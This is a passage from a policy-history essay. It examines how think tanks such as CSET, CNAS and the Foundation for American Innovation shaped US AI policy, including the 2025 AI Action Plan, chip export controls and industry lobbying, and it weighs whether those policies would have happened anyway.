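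Curl counted about 125 to 150 actions in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Many aimed to reduce regulation. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money for AI projects, and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden.

The evidence of influence is clearer for another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, than for CSET. The foundation had recommended replacing Biden's order on AI infrastructure and exempting data centres from some environmental reviews. One of the orders that Trump issued with the plan revoked Biden's infrastructure order and directed agencies to identify such exemptions, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order may reflect the foundation's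 recommendations, but Trump was already cancelling many of Biden's orders, and the companies building data centres wanted the same changes.

Some of the older agenda survived. Ball's office was to develop a way to stop malicious customers from ordering dangerous genetic material, a problem Open Philanthropy's grantees had worked on for years. The plan also called for better enforcement of the chip controls and new limits on parts for chipmaking machines. By 2025 many Republicans who had never worked with CSET held these views, so the plan's inclusion of them may reflect past influence but doesn't show that anyone at CSET was consulted. In January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Michael Kratsios, director of the science office, reduced the plan to three priorities: fewer barriers to innovation, more energy, and exports of American technology.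 The export priority is in tension with the chip controls.

### Would much the same have happened anyway?

A sceptic could argue that Washington would have adopted similar policies without CSET or CNAS's work on AI. Officials already wanted to compete with China, and Congress created the NSCAI before CSET existed. Schmidt had money, contacts and a platform. Technology companies had their own reasons to ask for research funding and government contracts. ChatGPT would later have forced governments to respond to AI, whatever think tanks had published.

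Of the five policies, only the executive order and the Action Plan can owe much to the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, after the NSCAI's report, the chip rule and the AI Bill of Rights. NIST published its framework two months later, but Congress had ordered the work nearly two years before ChatGPT's release. TIME credited Nelson with leading the White House's response to generative AI, yet her best-known document came out eight weeks before ChatGPT. The decision to define powerful systems by their compute also came from earlier work.

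Company lobbying explains some policies better than others, and it fits the Action Plan's hostility to state rules. Goldman (2025) wrote in June that big AI companies and the Washington establishment were "fusing interests". But the large sums came later. Axios reported in October 2025 that Build American AI, an industry group that wanted federal rules to replace state ones, was still preparing its first campaign. Its parent, Leading the Future, has raised $125 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale, according to Cooper (2026). That is more than Open Philanthropy gave CSET by 2021, though the money is for elections and advertising. On the other side, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, Axios reported.

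Lobbying explains the chip controls least well, since they cost Nvidia and the toolmakers sales. Schmidt's network could more easily have produced them. The NSCAI recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines in 2021, and its vice chair came from CNAS, which had recommended joint controls in 2019. Without the commission's internal records, nobody can say whether Schmidt, Work, Matheny or the staff proposed the idea. The documents that EPIC won in court would be a good place to look.

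Records could also settle other parts of the question. If early drafts of the chip rule contained a performance limit before Buchanan's group arrived, that would be strong evidence for the sceptic. So would proof that agencies wrote the reporting rules in Biden's order themselves and then asked RAND for them. Memos in which former CSET staff argued for these measures against reluctant colleagues would be evidence against the sceptic. Alan Estevez's recollection that the White House wanted more than Commerce did is evidence of that kind, but it concerns only chips.

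The sceptic's case is therefore stronger on the general direction of policy than on measures that needed a technical definition, such as a limit on a chip's performance or a reporting threshold based on compute. Some competition with China, some defence spending on AI and some response to ChatGPT would very likely have happened without either think tank, but few people outside these circles were working on the technical measures.

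### AI governance outside the security circle

Much of American AI governance never needed that kind of expertise. GAO listed five federal laws that placed AI requirements on agencies. Most concerned research or how the government buys and uses AI, and the fifth was the CHIPS Act. The list doesn't cover state laws, which by 2025 were important enough that the Action Plan tried to discourage them.

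Federal agencies were also applying older laws to AI. In the interview with Hendrix, Venkatasubramanian said that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Labor Department had both issued guidance on automated hiring. Alex Engler of Brookings described how the Federal Trade Commission had used its power to demand data from payment companies such as Venmo, and could check that data for discrimination. The EEOC could act against an employer that used a biased hiring tool but not against the company that sold it. The Labor Department could partly fill that gap through its power over federal contractors. Far fewer rules covered police use of AI. For example, investigators were using software to separate mixed DNA samples, and much of that work never came before a court.

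The people who worked on these problems had less money and were less organised than the security network. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Deborah Raji, who shared their concerns, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network was far better coordinated. A month later Biden signed an executive order that contained much of what the civil rights groups and the security network had asked for.
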